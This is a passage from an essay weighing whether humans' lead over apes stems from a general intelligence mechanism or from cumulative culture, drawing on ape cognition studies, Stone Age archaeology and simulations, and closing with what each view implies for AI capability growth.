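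The copying score therefore partly measures willingness to copy rather than ability. Willingness may matter just as much to a culture. Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, describe experiments in which people copied even useless steps, such as tapping a box before raking out the reward, while chimpanzees left them out. Skipping the useless steps is more sensible for that box, but copying every step works better for a recipe that needs wood ash for reasons nobody knows.

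Other critics doubt that captive apes can represent their species. Boesch (2020), in *Mothers, Environment, and Ontogeny Affect Cognition*, raises this objection to Povinelli's well-known experiments, which used seven young chimpanzees who had lost or been separated from their mothers and grew up together in a laboratory. He cites evidence that losing a mother and living in a dull environment both change the brain. In one comparison, wild capuchins chose working tools immediately and outperformed captive ones. Tomasello and Call (2008), in *Assessing the validity of ape-human comparisons*, had replied to an earlier version of this argument that no evidence showed captive apes were less able than wild ones, and that apes raised by humans may be more able. But if being raised by humans makes apes more able, that supports Boesch's main claim that rearing matters.

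Herrmann's group chose two-year-olds because they hadn't started school, but a two-year-old's brain is also far from fully developed. In 2014, Wobber and colleagues, including Herrmann and Tomasello, compared children aged two to four with chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages. The two-year-olds again matched the apes on physical tasks and did better on social ones. By four, the children were ahead on both, while four-year-old apes did about as well on the physical tasks as two-year-old apes.

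So the tie on physical tasks applies to children of one age. Tomasello could attribute the four-year-olds' results to two more years of learning from adults, while Cantlon and Piantadosi could attribute them to growth in the children's capacity. Both explanations fit. Invention without help develops surprisingly late, which slightly favours Tomasello. Laland and Seed report that children asked to make a tool on their own, for example by bending a wire into a hook (which a crow has also done), don't seem to outdo other flexible tool-using animals until they are eight or nine.

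### Relations between relations

Of the positions in comparative psychology, the closest to Yudkowsky's is that of Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008). In *Darwin's mistake*, they argue that animals notice relations they can perceive, such as one stick being longer than another, but that only humans reason about relations between relations. A preschool child can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest looks nothing like a doghouse. In their account, evolution added this ability to an ape's mind, and language, causal reasoning and understanding other minds all partly depend on it. They think language and culture can't fully explain the difference between humans and other animals.

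In the usual test, an animal sees a pair of objects and has to choose another pair whose members are related in the same way. If the sample is AA, the right answer is BB, not CD. If the sample is EF, the right answer is GH, not JJ. Chimpanzees, orangutans, a gorilla and baboons have all passed versions of this test, which seems to refute the claim.

Penn and colleagues reply that an animal can pass by judging how varied each display looks and choosing the one about as varied as the sample. Measured as entropy, the variety of a display of 16 identical icons is 0 bits, and that of 16 different icons is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. With only two icons, a "different" display has 1 bit, so it is harder to tell from a "same" display, which still has 0. Fagot and colleagues tested this in 2001 with two baboons and two people. When they cut the sample from 16 icons to two, the people's performance hardly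 changed. The baboons fell to chance on "different" trials but did as well as before on "same" trials, as one would expect if they were judging variety.

The experiment tested only two baboons, so it is weak evidence about apes. Results from children also complicate the argument. Children under five usually do badly on the matching test, but small changes to it help three-year-olds succeed. In a simpler task, where pairs of objects can switch on a toy, English-speaking children did better at 18 months than at three years, while Mandarin-speaking children succeeded at both ages. The English-speaking three-year-olds could presumably still see relations, but may have learned to attend to single objects. Apes might fail for a similar reason. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggests giving animals the experiences that lead to relational thought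 in children before concluding that they can't have it.

*How can I find what I want?* (Felsche, Völter and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that looks more like foraging. In it, 212 children aged three to five, 30 chimpanzees and 22 capuchin monkeys searched four containers for rewards. In one condition, each container held only good items or only poor ones. In the other, every container held half of each. Participants then received two new containers, both of which held only poor items, though they weren't shown this. A participant who has learned that containers are uniform should consider moving on after finding one poor item, while one who expects a mixture should keep looking.

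After a single poor item, 31 per cent of the children who had seen uniform containers switched, compared with 14 per cent of those who had seen mixed ones. For chimpanzees the figures were 15 and 4 per cent. The capuchins took nearly eight items before switching in either condition. When the team repeated the test with grapes and stones, six of eight capuchins in the uniform condition switched within five items, against three of eight in the mixed condition, but the sample is too small to show a real difference.

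The chimpanzees' result is promising but tentative. It was clear in only one of the three versions of the apparatus, and the percentages after one item come from only a few animals. Felsche and colleagues think it contradicts the view that flexible abstract reasoning is unique to humans. But they leave open whether expecting uniform containers involves a relation in Penn's sense, since the chimpanzees could be estimating how likely the next item is to match the last. A narrower version of Penn's claim could therefore still be true, in which apes can generalise from one situation to another but can't use the idea of "same" in further reasoning. If the result holds up, though, apes have at least the beginnings of this kind of thought, which fits somewhat better with humans having more of an old ability than with their having an entirely new one.

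### What chimpanzees do well

The most famous case of a chimpanzee outperforming people comes from a memory test with flashed numerals, devised by researchers at Kyoto University. Matsuzawa (2021) reports in *Primate Memory* that when five numerals appeared for as little as 210 milliseconds, an adult chimpanzee named Ai did about as well as university students trying the test for the first time. Three young chimpanzees, including her son Ayumu, did much better than the students.

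However, Ayumu had practised much more than the students. In 2010 Cook and Wilson reported that two students substantially outperformed Ayumu after enough practice. Matsuzawa maintains that no human has matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy with nine numerals, even after long practice. These claims don't conflict directly, because the nine-numeral test lets players study the screen until they first touch it, and people usually study it for 10 to 20 seconds.

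Whoever is right, this is a problem for the theory that humans have greater capacity, since the test seems to measure fairly directly how much a mind can take in. Cantwell, Buckholtz and colleagues, in *The origins of cognitive flexibility in chimpanzees*, cite another working-memory test in which chimpanzees did not differ significantly from school-age children. Children did better when problems required more planning or flexibility. Chimpanzees were also much better at using an object's location as a clue than at using its appearance. One-year-old children rely on location in the same way, but older ones don't, perhaps because language helps them combine the two.

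Chimpanzees are also better than psychologists expected at judging evidence. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, hid food in boxes at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda and gave the chimpanzees clues of different strength. Seeing the food was strong evidence, and hearing something rattle was weak. Each of the five experiments involved 15 to 23 chimpanzees, according to Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds*. ScienceAlert describes what they did:

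- In the first two experiments, chimpanzees who saw the strong evidence first usually kept their choice, and those who got the weak evidence first usually changed it.
- In the third, the experimenters removed the box with strong evidence. The chimpanzees mostly chose the box with weak evidence over one they knew nothing about.
- In the fourth, hearing a second piece of food drop into a box persuaded them more than hearing the same piece rattle twice.
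- In the fifth, the experimenters revealed that a clue was misleading, for example by showing that a stone had made the rattle. The chimpanzees then changed their minds more often.

The fifth experiment is the most impressive because the chimpanzees had to connect the new information with their reason for choosing the box. Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees represent and weigh evidence. In Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, Christopher Krupenye, a psychologist not involved in the study, agreed that this suggests reflection, but said the form of the chimpanzees' thoughts is unclear, since they may think mainly in pictures. Yudkowsky suggests that our ancestors became general reasoners when they began to think about their own thinking. The results count against this if any amount of such thinking was supposed to be enough,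 but he could still say that humans do far more of it.

Individual apes differ reliably in ability. Bohn, Völter and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains*, gave six tasks to 48 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans in ten sessions over a year and a half. Apes that did well at a task tended to keep doing well at it. Apes that were good at one nonsocial task also tended to be good at the others. Scores on the social tasks did not correlate with each other or with scores on the nonsocial tasks.

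We would expect this pattern if apes already have some general ability for physical problems, as the larger-brain account requires. It also fits the idea that human evolution drew separate social skills together, since Neuroscience News' *Great Apes Shatter Human Models of Social Intelligence* notes that such skills tend to develop as a cluster in people. But the sample was small. An ape's upbringing and experience of research also predicted its scores, so apes used to experiments could do well at several tasks without being cleverer.

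### Learning what nobody could invent

The ratchet needs learners who can take over a skill and build on it. *Identification of the social and cognitive processes underlying human cumulative culture* (Dean, Kendal and colleagues, 2012) reports the puzzle-box experiment that Cantlon and Piantadosi cite, which tested groups of capuchins, chimpanzees and children aged three and four. Each of the box's three stages gave a better reward than the last. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached the third stage in 30 hours, and no capuchin reached it in 53 hours. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children gave each other instructions, copied each other and shared their rewards, and those who received more of this help got further.

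The original experiment did not test what a child could do alone, which weakens what looks like strong evidence for the cultural account. The follow-up paper *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* reports that some children tested alone reached the last stage. This suggests that part of the children's success came from being better at a physical puzzle. That fits Herrmann's conclusion less well than the views of Yudkowsky or of Cantlon and Piantadosi, though three- and four-year-olds have already had years of experience with boxes, buttons and lids. Victoria Horner, one of the primatologists who criticised Herrmann's tests, said in Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t* that the data don't show that chimpanzees completely lack cumulative culture.

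Two experiments from 2024 tested whether animals can learn from one another something that none of them would discover alone. In one, van Leeuwen and colleagues gave two groups of chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia, 66 animals in all, a machine that released peanuts. To use it, a chimpanzee had to pick up a wooden ball, hold a drawer open, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. In three months, none of them worked out how to do this. The team then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and over the next three months 14 others learned to use the machine.

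Bridges and colleagues found something similar in bumblebees. To get sugar water from a puzzle box, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then a red one, with no reward for the first step. Bees left with the box for up to 24 days never opened it. The experimenters trained a few demonstrators by initially rewarding the first step. Five of the 15 bees that then spent time with a demonstrator learned the whole sequence without being rewarded for the first step.

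These experiments refute the simplest version of the claim that only humans can learn from others what they couldn't invent themselves. A bumblebee's brain has about a million neurons, so this ability doesn't require a human-sized brain. But in both experiments, humans designed the problem and taught the first solver. The animals passed on one such skill, and nobody has shown them adding a step that the next learners then used. In the fidelity model, chimpanzees and bees can have a fairly high *p* for a short sequence of movements and still produce few improvements worth copying. Humans would have to differ in the rate of improvement, the length of the sequences they can copy, or both, and greater individual ability would help with each.

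### Apes who grew up with people

If culture accounts for most of the gap, an ape who grows up in a human culture should gain a great deal from it. Several people have raised apes this way. In the early 1930s, Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, beside their baby son for nine months. Gua was ahead of the boy in some practical skills but never began to speak, and the boy started to imitate her food calls. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, the Hayeses gave a chimpanzee named Viki years of speech training, and she learned to say about four words. Later researchers blamed apes' poor control of their voices for these results and taught them signs or symbols instead.

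Those methods worked better, but learning was slow. In the Kyoto project, Ai needed 57 daily sessions to learn symbols for eight objects, and two other young chimpanzees needed 83 and 104. Matsuzawa reports that by the age of five, Ai could label five red pencils with symbols for the object, the colour and the number.

Kanzi, the bonobo who learned to use a symbol keyboard, did better with much less training. He picked up his first symbols as an infant while researchers were trying to teach his adoptive mother. When he was eight, Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues gave him and a two-year-old girl 660 spoken requests, many of them so odd that neither could have heard them before. Kanzi carried out 72 per cent correctly and the girl 66 per cent. He also learned to strike sharp flakes from stones and cut a cord with them to reach food, although his flakes were cruder than the oldest ones archaeologists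 attribute to human ancestors.

Upbringing also affects copying. In 1993 Tomasello, Savage-Rumbaugh and Kruger compared apes raised by people with captive apes raised by their mothers. The apes raised by people imitated new actions about as often as children aged 18 and 30 months, while the others rarely did. Chimpanzees raised differently could therefore score higher than the 10 per cent Herrmann found for copying, and Boesch is right that experience matters.

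But Kanzi's utterances stayed short, and an ordinary child is far ahead of him by school age. No ape raised by people has learned to read a story, do long division or teach a skill to a class. This is the best behavioural evidence that human abilities require something in the individual that apes lack, as well as human culture. Ngo's prediction about chimpanzees doing manual jobs remains open, because he imagined animals with human motivation and attention as well as a human upbringing. Kanzi had only the upbringing, and he learned faster than most psychologists thought an ape could.

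### Children who had to make their own language

The opposite experiment, raising children without culture, would be unethical. Some cases of child abuse come close. Genie, a Californian girl whose father kept her in near-total isolation until she was 13, learned many words after her rescue in 1970 but never mastered ordinary grammar. Abuse, hunger or an earlier disability might each explain that, so such cases can't show much about the effect of growing up without culture.

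Deaf children in hearing families are a better test. If nobody around them signs, they receive food, affection and company, but no language they can perceive. Many invent gestures, called home signs, to communicate with their families. In 1998 Goldin-Meadow and Mylander reported that deaf children in the United States and Taiwan put these gestures in consistent orders. The children's gesture systems were more like those of children in the other country than like their own mothers' gestures, so the children can't simply have copied their mothers.

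In Nicaragua, home signs grew into a language. Most deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another until the late 1970s, when a school in Managua began bringing them together. The teachers concentrated on spoken Spanish, with little success. The children combined their home signs into a shared system in the playground and on the bus, and younger children who joined later made it more regular. In 2004 Senghas, Kita and Özyürek asked signers of different generations to describe a cartoon cat rolling down a hill. The earliest signers often showed the rolling and the descent in one movement, as hearing people do when they gesture. Later signers usually made one sign for rolling and another for going down, which they could use separately in other sentences.

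Tomasello and Rakoczy's guess that a child alone on an island would think much like an ape is hard to reconcile with this, at least for communication. Chimpanzees have lived in groups for millions of years without inventing anything comparable, and these children did it within a generation. The children must have had something that apes lack, which could be Merge, a motive to share thoughts, or enough capacity to hold several signs in mind. A home signer who never meets another deaf person doesn't develop a full language, so the children also needed each other.

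Research on Nicaraguan signers also shows how much individuals depend on the language they inherit. Pyers and Senghas found in 2009 that adults who had learned an early form of Nicaraguan Sign Language, with few signs for thinking and knowing, often failed to predict what someone with a false belief would do. Younger signers who had more of these signs did better. Two years later, the older group had learned more of the signs and understood false beliefs better. Many theories treat this social ability as distinctively human, but these adults had only partly developed it by their twenties.

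In 2011 Spaepen and colleagues tested four deaf Nicaraguan adults who still used only home signs. They had jobs, handled money and could judge amounts roughly, but they became unreliable above three when they had to match a row of objects exactly. Their inborn abilities didn't give them exact numbers without a list of counting words. Yudkowsky could answer that a child with the same kind of brain learns to count easily once taught the list, whereas the chimpanzee Ai needed years of training to label a few small numbers.

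## When the human advantage appeared

Researchers need fossils and the objects our ancestors left behind to learn when humans and apes became so different, because comparing living apes with children can't date the change. The timing bears on the argument for a core because, if evolution produced one decisive mechanism, we might expect human abilities to rise suddenly soon after it appeared. If Henrich is right, useful knowledge should have begun to build up first and brains grown in response.

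### A dated sequence

The Stone Age dates below come mainly from *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) and *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (Colagè and d’Errico, 2025). The last column assumes that humans and chimpanzees split six million years ago.

| Event | Years ago | Share of the time since the split that had passed |
|---|---|---|
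| Oldest known stone tools | 3.3 million | 45% |
| Brains clearly larger than an ape's | about 2 million | 67% |
| First handaxes | 1.75 million | 71% |
| Secure evidence of fire use | 780,000 | 87% |
| First *Homo sapiens* | about 300,000 | 95% |
| First ornaments | 140,000 | 97.7% |
| Paintings of recognisable things | 45,000 | 99.3% |
| Farming | about 12,000 | 99.8% |
| Writing | about 5,000 | 99.9% |
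| Steam-powered industry | about 250 | 99.996% |

The Stone Age dates come from secure finds, and the true beginnings were probably earlier. Key estimates from the spacing of known sites that toolmaking began about 3.9 million years ago. Possible traces of fire go back 1 to 1.5 million years.

The most likely makers of the oldest tools are *Kenyanthropus* and *Australopithecus afarensis*, whose brain was little larger than a chimpanzee's. Stone tools therefore came well before most of the growth in brain size. This supports the view that cultural change came first, but only modestly, because chimpanzees also use tools and their brains have stayed small.

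Human brains had reached roughly their present size by the time *Homo sapiens* appeared. Human power over the world has grown enormously since then. Measured crudely by population, it went from a few million people when farming began to about a billion in 1800 and more than eight billion today. Algebra, astrophysics and the Moon landing, the usual examples in the argument for a core, all date from the last 5,000 years. So the small biological change and the huge gain in ability that the argument links happened mostly at different times.

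Inventions also became more frequent after brains stopped growing. Colagè and d’Errico list 103 techniques and customs, from stone hammers to poison, with the date at which each becomes well established in the archaeological record. Sorting them by date gives these rates:

| Years ago | New techniques and customs | Per 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million to 600,000 | 18 | 0.7 |
| 600,000 to 300,000 | 18 | 6 |
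| 300,000 to 100,000 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Last 100,000 | 52 | 52 |

The list probably exaggerates the recent rise, since it includes eight kinds of painting, engraving and carving from the last 50,000 years as separate items. Older objects have also had longer to rot, but Colagè and d'Errico scored every item for how well it survives and how easily archaeologists can recognise it, and found no significant relation between those scores and the item's date. That is reassuring about the items on the list, though the scores don't cover customs that left nothing behind. Still, only a great deal of miscounting could produce a final rate almost eighty times the first.

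### Counting the steps in a stone tool

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, looked for when stone tools became too complicated for one person to invent. They divided the making of each tool into *procedural units*. In Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*, Paige compares these units to the steps of a recipe. Making a 2.6-million-year-old sharp flake from Ethiopia took three steps. Paige's *Dataset describing presence or absence of stone tool making techniques in assemblages* records only whether the makers used a technique, so striking a hundred similar flakes counts the same as striking one. The analysis covered 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology traced back more than half a million*.

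They also needed a baseline for how complicated a tool can get without cumulative culture. For this they used the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, stones that untrained people had flaked in experiments, and stones flaked at random, which took one to six steps to make. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports that ancient tools stayed within this range until 1.8 million years ago. Over the next 1.2 million years they took four to seven steps, only slightly above the baseline. After about 600,000 years ago they took 5 to 18. Paige and Perreault conclude that our ancestors depended on cumulative culture by then.

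The untrained volunteers had modern brains and had used tools all their lives, so they probably did better than an early hominin would have alone. Tools well above the baseline are therefore good evidence of accumulated knowledge. The size of the rise is less certain. The sample includes tools from Greenland, Oceania and the Americas, which people settled fairly recently, and a larger sample of recent tools is more likely to contain an extreme case. But many tools from soon after 600,000 years ago already took more than ten steps.

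The date is the latest that fits the evidence, and the true one may be earlier. The anthropologist Alex Mesoudi pointed out to Scientific American that people may have built up knowledge of ropes, nets and wooden structures much earlier without leaving a trace. The date also depends on what is measured. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* compares how deeply actions nest inside one another, as when a toolmaker prepares an edge in order to strike a flake in order to thin a blade. Making handaxes involved deeper nesting than making the simpler tools that came before them, and the difference was about three times as large as the one between those simpler tools and chimpanzee tool use. By this measure, the big step came with handaxes, 1.75 million years ago.

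Henrich thinks cumulative culture began well over a million years ago and drove the growth of the brain. This is hard to maintain if it began only 600,000 years ago, because the average *Homo erectus* brain was already about halfway in size between those of *Australopithecus afarensis* and Ice Age people. Some of the skulls behind that average are younger than 600,000 years, but much of the growth had clearly happened by then. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* also argues that individual hominins could have worked out the earliest toolmaking techniques on their own. In that case something else must have driven the first half of the growth, such as richer food, social competition or the value of solving problems alone. Henrich can still appeal to the ropes and nets, but his theory would then depend on objects nobody has found.

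### Learning to make a handaxe

*Evolutionary neuroscience of cumulative culture* (Stout and Hecht, 2017) contrasts two kinds of explanation for human culture. In *individual cognition* accounts, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker's, people became more intelligent, so they could invent more and master harder skills. In *cultural evolution* accounts, such as Boyd and Richerson's, people became better at copying each other, so they stopped losing what earlier generations had learned.

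Both sides agree that culture is so useful that even a small start should lead to more, which raises the question of why only humans got started. Pinker answers that our ancestors happened to have an unusual collection of traits that made intelligence advantageous. Boyd and Richerson suggest that skill at copying began as a by-product of something else, such as predicting what rivals would do. Stout and Hecht object that these answers leave unexplained why the starting conditions were so rare.

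Their own evidence comes partly from teaching people to make stone tools. A toolmaker strikes flakes from a stone, and one bad blow can ruin the piece. After 22 months of training, with an average of 167 hours of practice, volunteers understood the methods much better, but their striking accuracy had improved little. In experiments where each learner teaches the next, knowledge of toolmaking fades quickly when people have little time to practise, even if they can explain it in words.

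A learner can't see exactly how hard a toolmaker strikes or how firmly the other hand holds the stone, so learners have to watch, try, fail and watch again. Copying a difficult skill therefore takes a good deal of individual problem-solving, in toolmaking as in linear algebra. A species that got better at individual learning would also get better at culture.

Stout and Hecht reach a similar view from brain scans. A bundle of nerve fibres connects areas that handle movement and touch with the prefrontal cortex, which people use to plan several steps. The bundle extends strongly into the right prefrontal cortex in humans but only weakly in chimpanzees. People use the area where it ends when they make handaxes of the more refined kind that appeared about 700,000 years ago, and when they watch someone else make one. That area is part of a network that neuroscientists associate with general problem-solving.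 If one system serves both planning and learning from others, the two abilities didn't have to evolve separately.

The scans are weaker evidence about what evolution changed, because toolmaking lessons altered these same fibres in adults. Similarly, learning to read reliably produces a patch of the brain that specialises in written words, although writing is far too recent for such a patch to have evolved. Some of the difference between human and chimpanzee brains could therefore come from growing up in a human culture.

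Stout and Hecht also see toolmaking and brain size changing together about 2 million, 1.7 million and 700,000 years ago. They describe the tools made before about 2 million years ago as scattered and showing no progress. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) have since found no gap in the early African sites long enough to suggest that toolmakers lost the skill. We would expect toolmaking and brain size to change together repeatedly if brains and culture were driving each other. But the dates aren't precise enough to show which changed first each time.

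### A loop between brains and culture

Archaeologists have the same problem with the hand. A small projection of bone that steadies the middle finger under load first appears in a fossil 1.42 million years old, some 300,000 years after the first handaxes. Key thinks nobody can tell without better evidence whether using handaxes favoured stronger hands or stronger hands made handaxes possible. Such puzzles are common in gene–culture coevolution, because genetic and cultural changes make each other more useful.

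In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues simulated such a loop for brains. They started with 50 groups of ten individuals and let them evolve for 200,000 generations, or five to six million years. Each individual has a brain of size *b* and an amount *a* of useful knowledge, which can't exceed *b*. Individuals also inherit tendencies to learn from others instead of alone, to learn from adults besides their parent, and to pick out the adults who know most.

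Large brains are costly. An individual's chance of dying before it breeds is

(*b*²/10,000) × e^(−λ*a*/*b*)

where λ represents how much knowledge improves survival. With λ at 1, a brain of size 50 brings a 25 per cent risk of death if it is empty and about 9 per cent if it is full. Knowledge can also bring a larger share of the births, and a group that knows more can support more members.

On average, an individual who learns alone acquires a fixed share of what its brain could hold, while one who learns from others acquires a fixed share of what its teacher knows. Suppose the teacher knows 20 units and the share is 90 per cent. The average pupil learns 18, but a lucky one might end up with 22, and the next generation can learn from that one. Knowledge can grow this way until brains can hold no more, and the benefits of larger brains then outweigh their drawbacks. Larger brains hold more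 knowledge, more knowledge supports larger groups, and larger groups contain more lucky pupils to copy.

Brains and culture grow rapidly together only under narrow conditions. Copying has to be very accurate, and the environment has to reward knowledge well. Individual learning has to be good enough to produce something worth copying, but not so good that copying is pointless. Knowledge should also affect breeding success only slightly. When the best-informed individuals had most of the offspring, brains grew quickly at first, but individual learning drove that growth. The groups then lost the variety they needed to switch to learning from each other, and often died out.

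The simulation in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (Markov and Markov, 2020) also produced a runaway loop. The loop was more likely when some learned behaviours helped the individual and others helped the group.

Simulations can show that such a loop is possible, but not that our ancestors went through one. Muthukrishna's team also uses a single number for a brain's size, complexity and organisation. In the simulation, having more neurons is therefore the same as having a better algorithm, so the results can't help us choose between Yudkowsky's view and the view that the human brain is just a larger ape brain.

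### What remains of "brain or culture?"

If a loop of this kind operated, Yudkowsky's point about joint causes also applies to the evolution of brains and culture. Suppose that brainpower and knowledge both start at 1, and that each grows at every step by a tenth of the other. After 50 steps, both reach 117. If brainpower stays fixed at 1, knowledge reaches only 6, and the same is true of brainpower if knowledge stays fixed. So 111 of the 116 units that knowledge gained required both to grow, and there is no sensible way to divide the credit for those 111 between the two.

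The dates give little evidence about what started the loop, or about whether it favoured better general reasoning or a collection of small aids to learning. They are more useful for deciding whether the later gains needed further changes in the brain.

Farming began independently in the Middle East, China, New Guinea and Mexico, among peoples whose ancestors had been largely separate for tens of thousands of years. The simplest explanation is that they all inherited the necessary abilities from common ancestors. The oldest division among living people is between the San of southern Africa and everyone else, and geneticists think it began more than 200,000 years ago. Children from both groups can learn algebra at school. The ability to learn it must therefore be at least that old, unless it evolved more than once or spread later through interbreeding.

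Knowledge could keep growing after difficult births had limited brain size. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* suggests that people divided knowledge among specialists, spent more of their youth learning, and eventually set up schools to make copying more accurate. None of these changes required a better brain, which supports the cultural explanation of the last 12,000 years, whatever happened earlier.

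### Neanderthals

Neanderthals, whose brains were as large as ours, may have had cumulative culture for as long as we have. Paige and Perreault's date is close to when the Neanderthal line separated from our own, so both species could have inherited it from a shared ancestor. Scientific American reports that Neanderthal tools took 9 to 13 steps to make. Some Neanderthals carefully shaped a stone so that they could knock a finished spear point off it, a more complicated method than the one *Homo sapiens* used to make blades at around the same time.

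Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago without having farmed or written anything, but nobody else had by then either, so this does not show that they lacked the core despite their large brains. The fair comparison is with *Homo sapiens* of the same period, and for most of the time the two species coexisted, neither was clearly ahead in technology.

The difference becomes clearer in the last 100,000 years, when *Homo sapiens* began to make far more ornaments, fine bone tools and eventually pictures. But other humans may have painted too. In 2018 Hoffmann and colleagues dated painted marks in three Spanish caves to at least 64,000 years ago, before *Homo sapiens* is known to have reached Spain, although other researchers dispute the dates.

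Yudkowsky could say that *Homo sapiens* had by then evolved an improvement that Neanderthals lacked. Henrich's explanation doesn't require any difference between individual Neanderthals and individual *Homo sapiens*. Neanderthals lived in small, scattered groups (some of their genomes contain signs of inbreeding), so each learner had few people to learn from. Both explanations fit the Neanderthal case, which is better evidence against the simpler idea that any species with a brain of our size and some cumulative culture will soon dominate the planet.

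### A long wait

The history of *Homo sapiens* raises a similar problem for proponents of a core. If our species had a core 300,000 years ago, nearly 290,000 years passed before farming began, and the core had surprisingly little effect in that time. A mechanism that let each person solve almost any problem should presumably have led to larger changes sooner.

One response is that the core arrived later. Yudkowsky treats the human ascent as lasting about 50,000 years, which would fit the spread of pictures and ornaments. In 2018 Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz reported that the human braincase reached its present rounded shape only between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, so the brain's organisation may have kept changing after its size stopped increasing. But a decisive mutation 50,000 years ago would have had to spread to populations that had separated long before.

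A better reply is that knowledge takes time to build. Nobody could have made a steam engine before people knew how to work metal, and for most of our history there were few people to discover anything. If the population averaged one million before farming, which is a rough guess, then people lived a combined 290 billion years or so between the first *Homo sapiens* and the first farmers. Since 1800, people have lived about 630 billion years, more than twice as many, and many of them could read what others had found out.

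Climate probably delayed farming too. The last ice age was cold, dry and changeable, and people in several regions took up farming within a few thousand years of its end. We may also underestimate what early people could do. Colagè and d'Errico cite research on present-day African foragers, who have minds like anyone else's. These foragers may still leave few lasting signs of their symbolic life because they move often and use materials that decay.

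These replies make it quite believable that people had a core for 300,000 years before it led to physics. But accepting them also means accepting much of Henrich's argument. If people with a core needed that long, and eventually billions of collaborators, to get from stone points to rockets, then the contrast between chimpanzees and the Moon landing greatly overstates what the core does for any one mind.

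## Whether AI systems repeat the human jump

If the human lead over chimpanzees came from a general mechanism, AI systems might one day gain a similar lead over humans. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky considered a sceptic's reply that humans owe their lead to crossing thresholds that can be crossed only once. One possible threshold is the ability to accumulate knowledge, though Yudkowsky suggested that humans may be only 1 per cent of the way past it. Another is the ability to think in abstractions.

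### A threshold of abstraction

People can think about the number 37, which Yudkowsky says chimpanzees can't represent. Perhaps any mind that reaches the human level of abstraction can think about anything thinkable. Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002) is set in a future where this is true and fast computers run human-level minds but no superintelligent ones. The idea resembles the Church–Turing thesis in computer science, which implies that the calculator with one new instruction could run any program, given enough time and memory.

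Yudkowsky thinks the comparison fails. Some people never manage to understand linear algebra. If such a person were immortal and never bored, they could simulate John von Neumann by hand on an endless paper tape. They still wouldn't understand linear algebra, because the understanding would be on the tape. He thinks a mind's abilities depend in practice on which ideas it can represent directly, and that other minds could represent many more than humans can. For example, a mind that could rewrite its own code to suit each new problem would handle ideas that no human brain represents well.

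A sceptic can combine the two thresholds and argue that the Moon landing required mainly large numbers of people, shared knowledge and one step up in abstraction. If so, larger brains and better algorithms added little else, and an AI that improved on both would gain little. Yudkowsky accepts that our ancestors crossed thresholds, but he doubts that such a young species is already 99 per cent of the way past them, and he is "extremely skeptical" that no large ones remain. People still can't, for example, add hardware to their brains, edit their own code or follow a very long argument without errors.

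These examples show that AI could have advantages humans lack, but not that any would matter as much as the step from ape to human. The percentages don't help, because nobody has a scale for measuring them. Yudkowsky also admits that it is hard to use growth records to confirm or refute a supposed one-time gain, and in a sense every gain is one-time, because an invention like the steam engine can only be made once.

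### Fewer errors per step

Carl Shulman argued that a mind that makes fewer errors per step can carry a long chain of reasoning much further, which suggests that AI systems might still gain from making fewer errors. He expected this to matter in programming, engineering, management, strategy and persuasion. He also thought AI systems might form a kind of "super-culture" that humans can't.

If each step of a task independently goes wrong with probability *e*, a reasoner has an even chance of completing about 0.69/*e* steps without an error. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore lets it complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

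METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50 per cent success rate. METR used to estimate that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an account of its early-2026 update, the horizons of recent models had doubled about every three and a half months, or grown roughly tenfold a year. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3, so the growth rate is better established than the length of the horizons.

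Such steady growth can look like a jump to someone who looks at only one kind of job. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours and errors occur at a constant rate. A model with a one-hour horizon finishes the job about once in a thousand attempts, while a model with a 100-hour horizon finishes it 93 per cent of the time. If horizons grow tenfold a year, the second model arrives only two years after the first, and neither needs a mechanism that earlier models lacked. Something similar could have happened to our ancestors if algebra requires longer chains of thought than an ape can complete.

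### What each account expects of language models

Ngo and others who explain the human gap by culture do not expect culture to produce a second jump in AI systems, because language models learn mainly by predicting text in an enormous collection of human writing. As long as people produce nearly everything worth learning, each new model learns from much the same stock of knowledge, and better learners should extract more of it gradually. This reasoning stops applying once AI systems add a great deal to that stock themselves. They could copy skills to one another almost perfectly, so a second round of cultural growth might be much faster than the first.

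On the core view, a model without the core would learn many shallow patterns. Once training produced the core, the model would improve sharply in unrelated subjects at once. Ngo thought instead that memorising patterns gradually becomes general intelligence, because a system can hold more and more patterns about the world only by understanding how they fit together. He admitted that he had come to this view after seeing the GPT models. Yudkowsky replied that someone could accept this view and still doubt that models built exactly like GPT-3 would ever generalise as deeply as people do.

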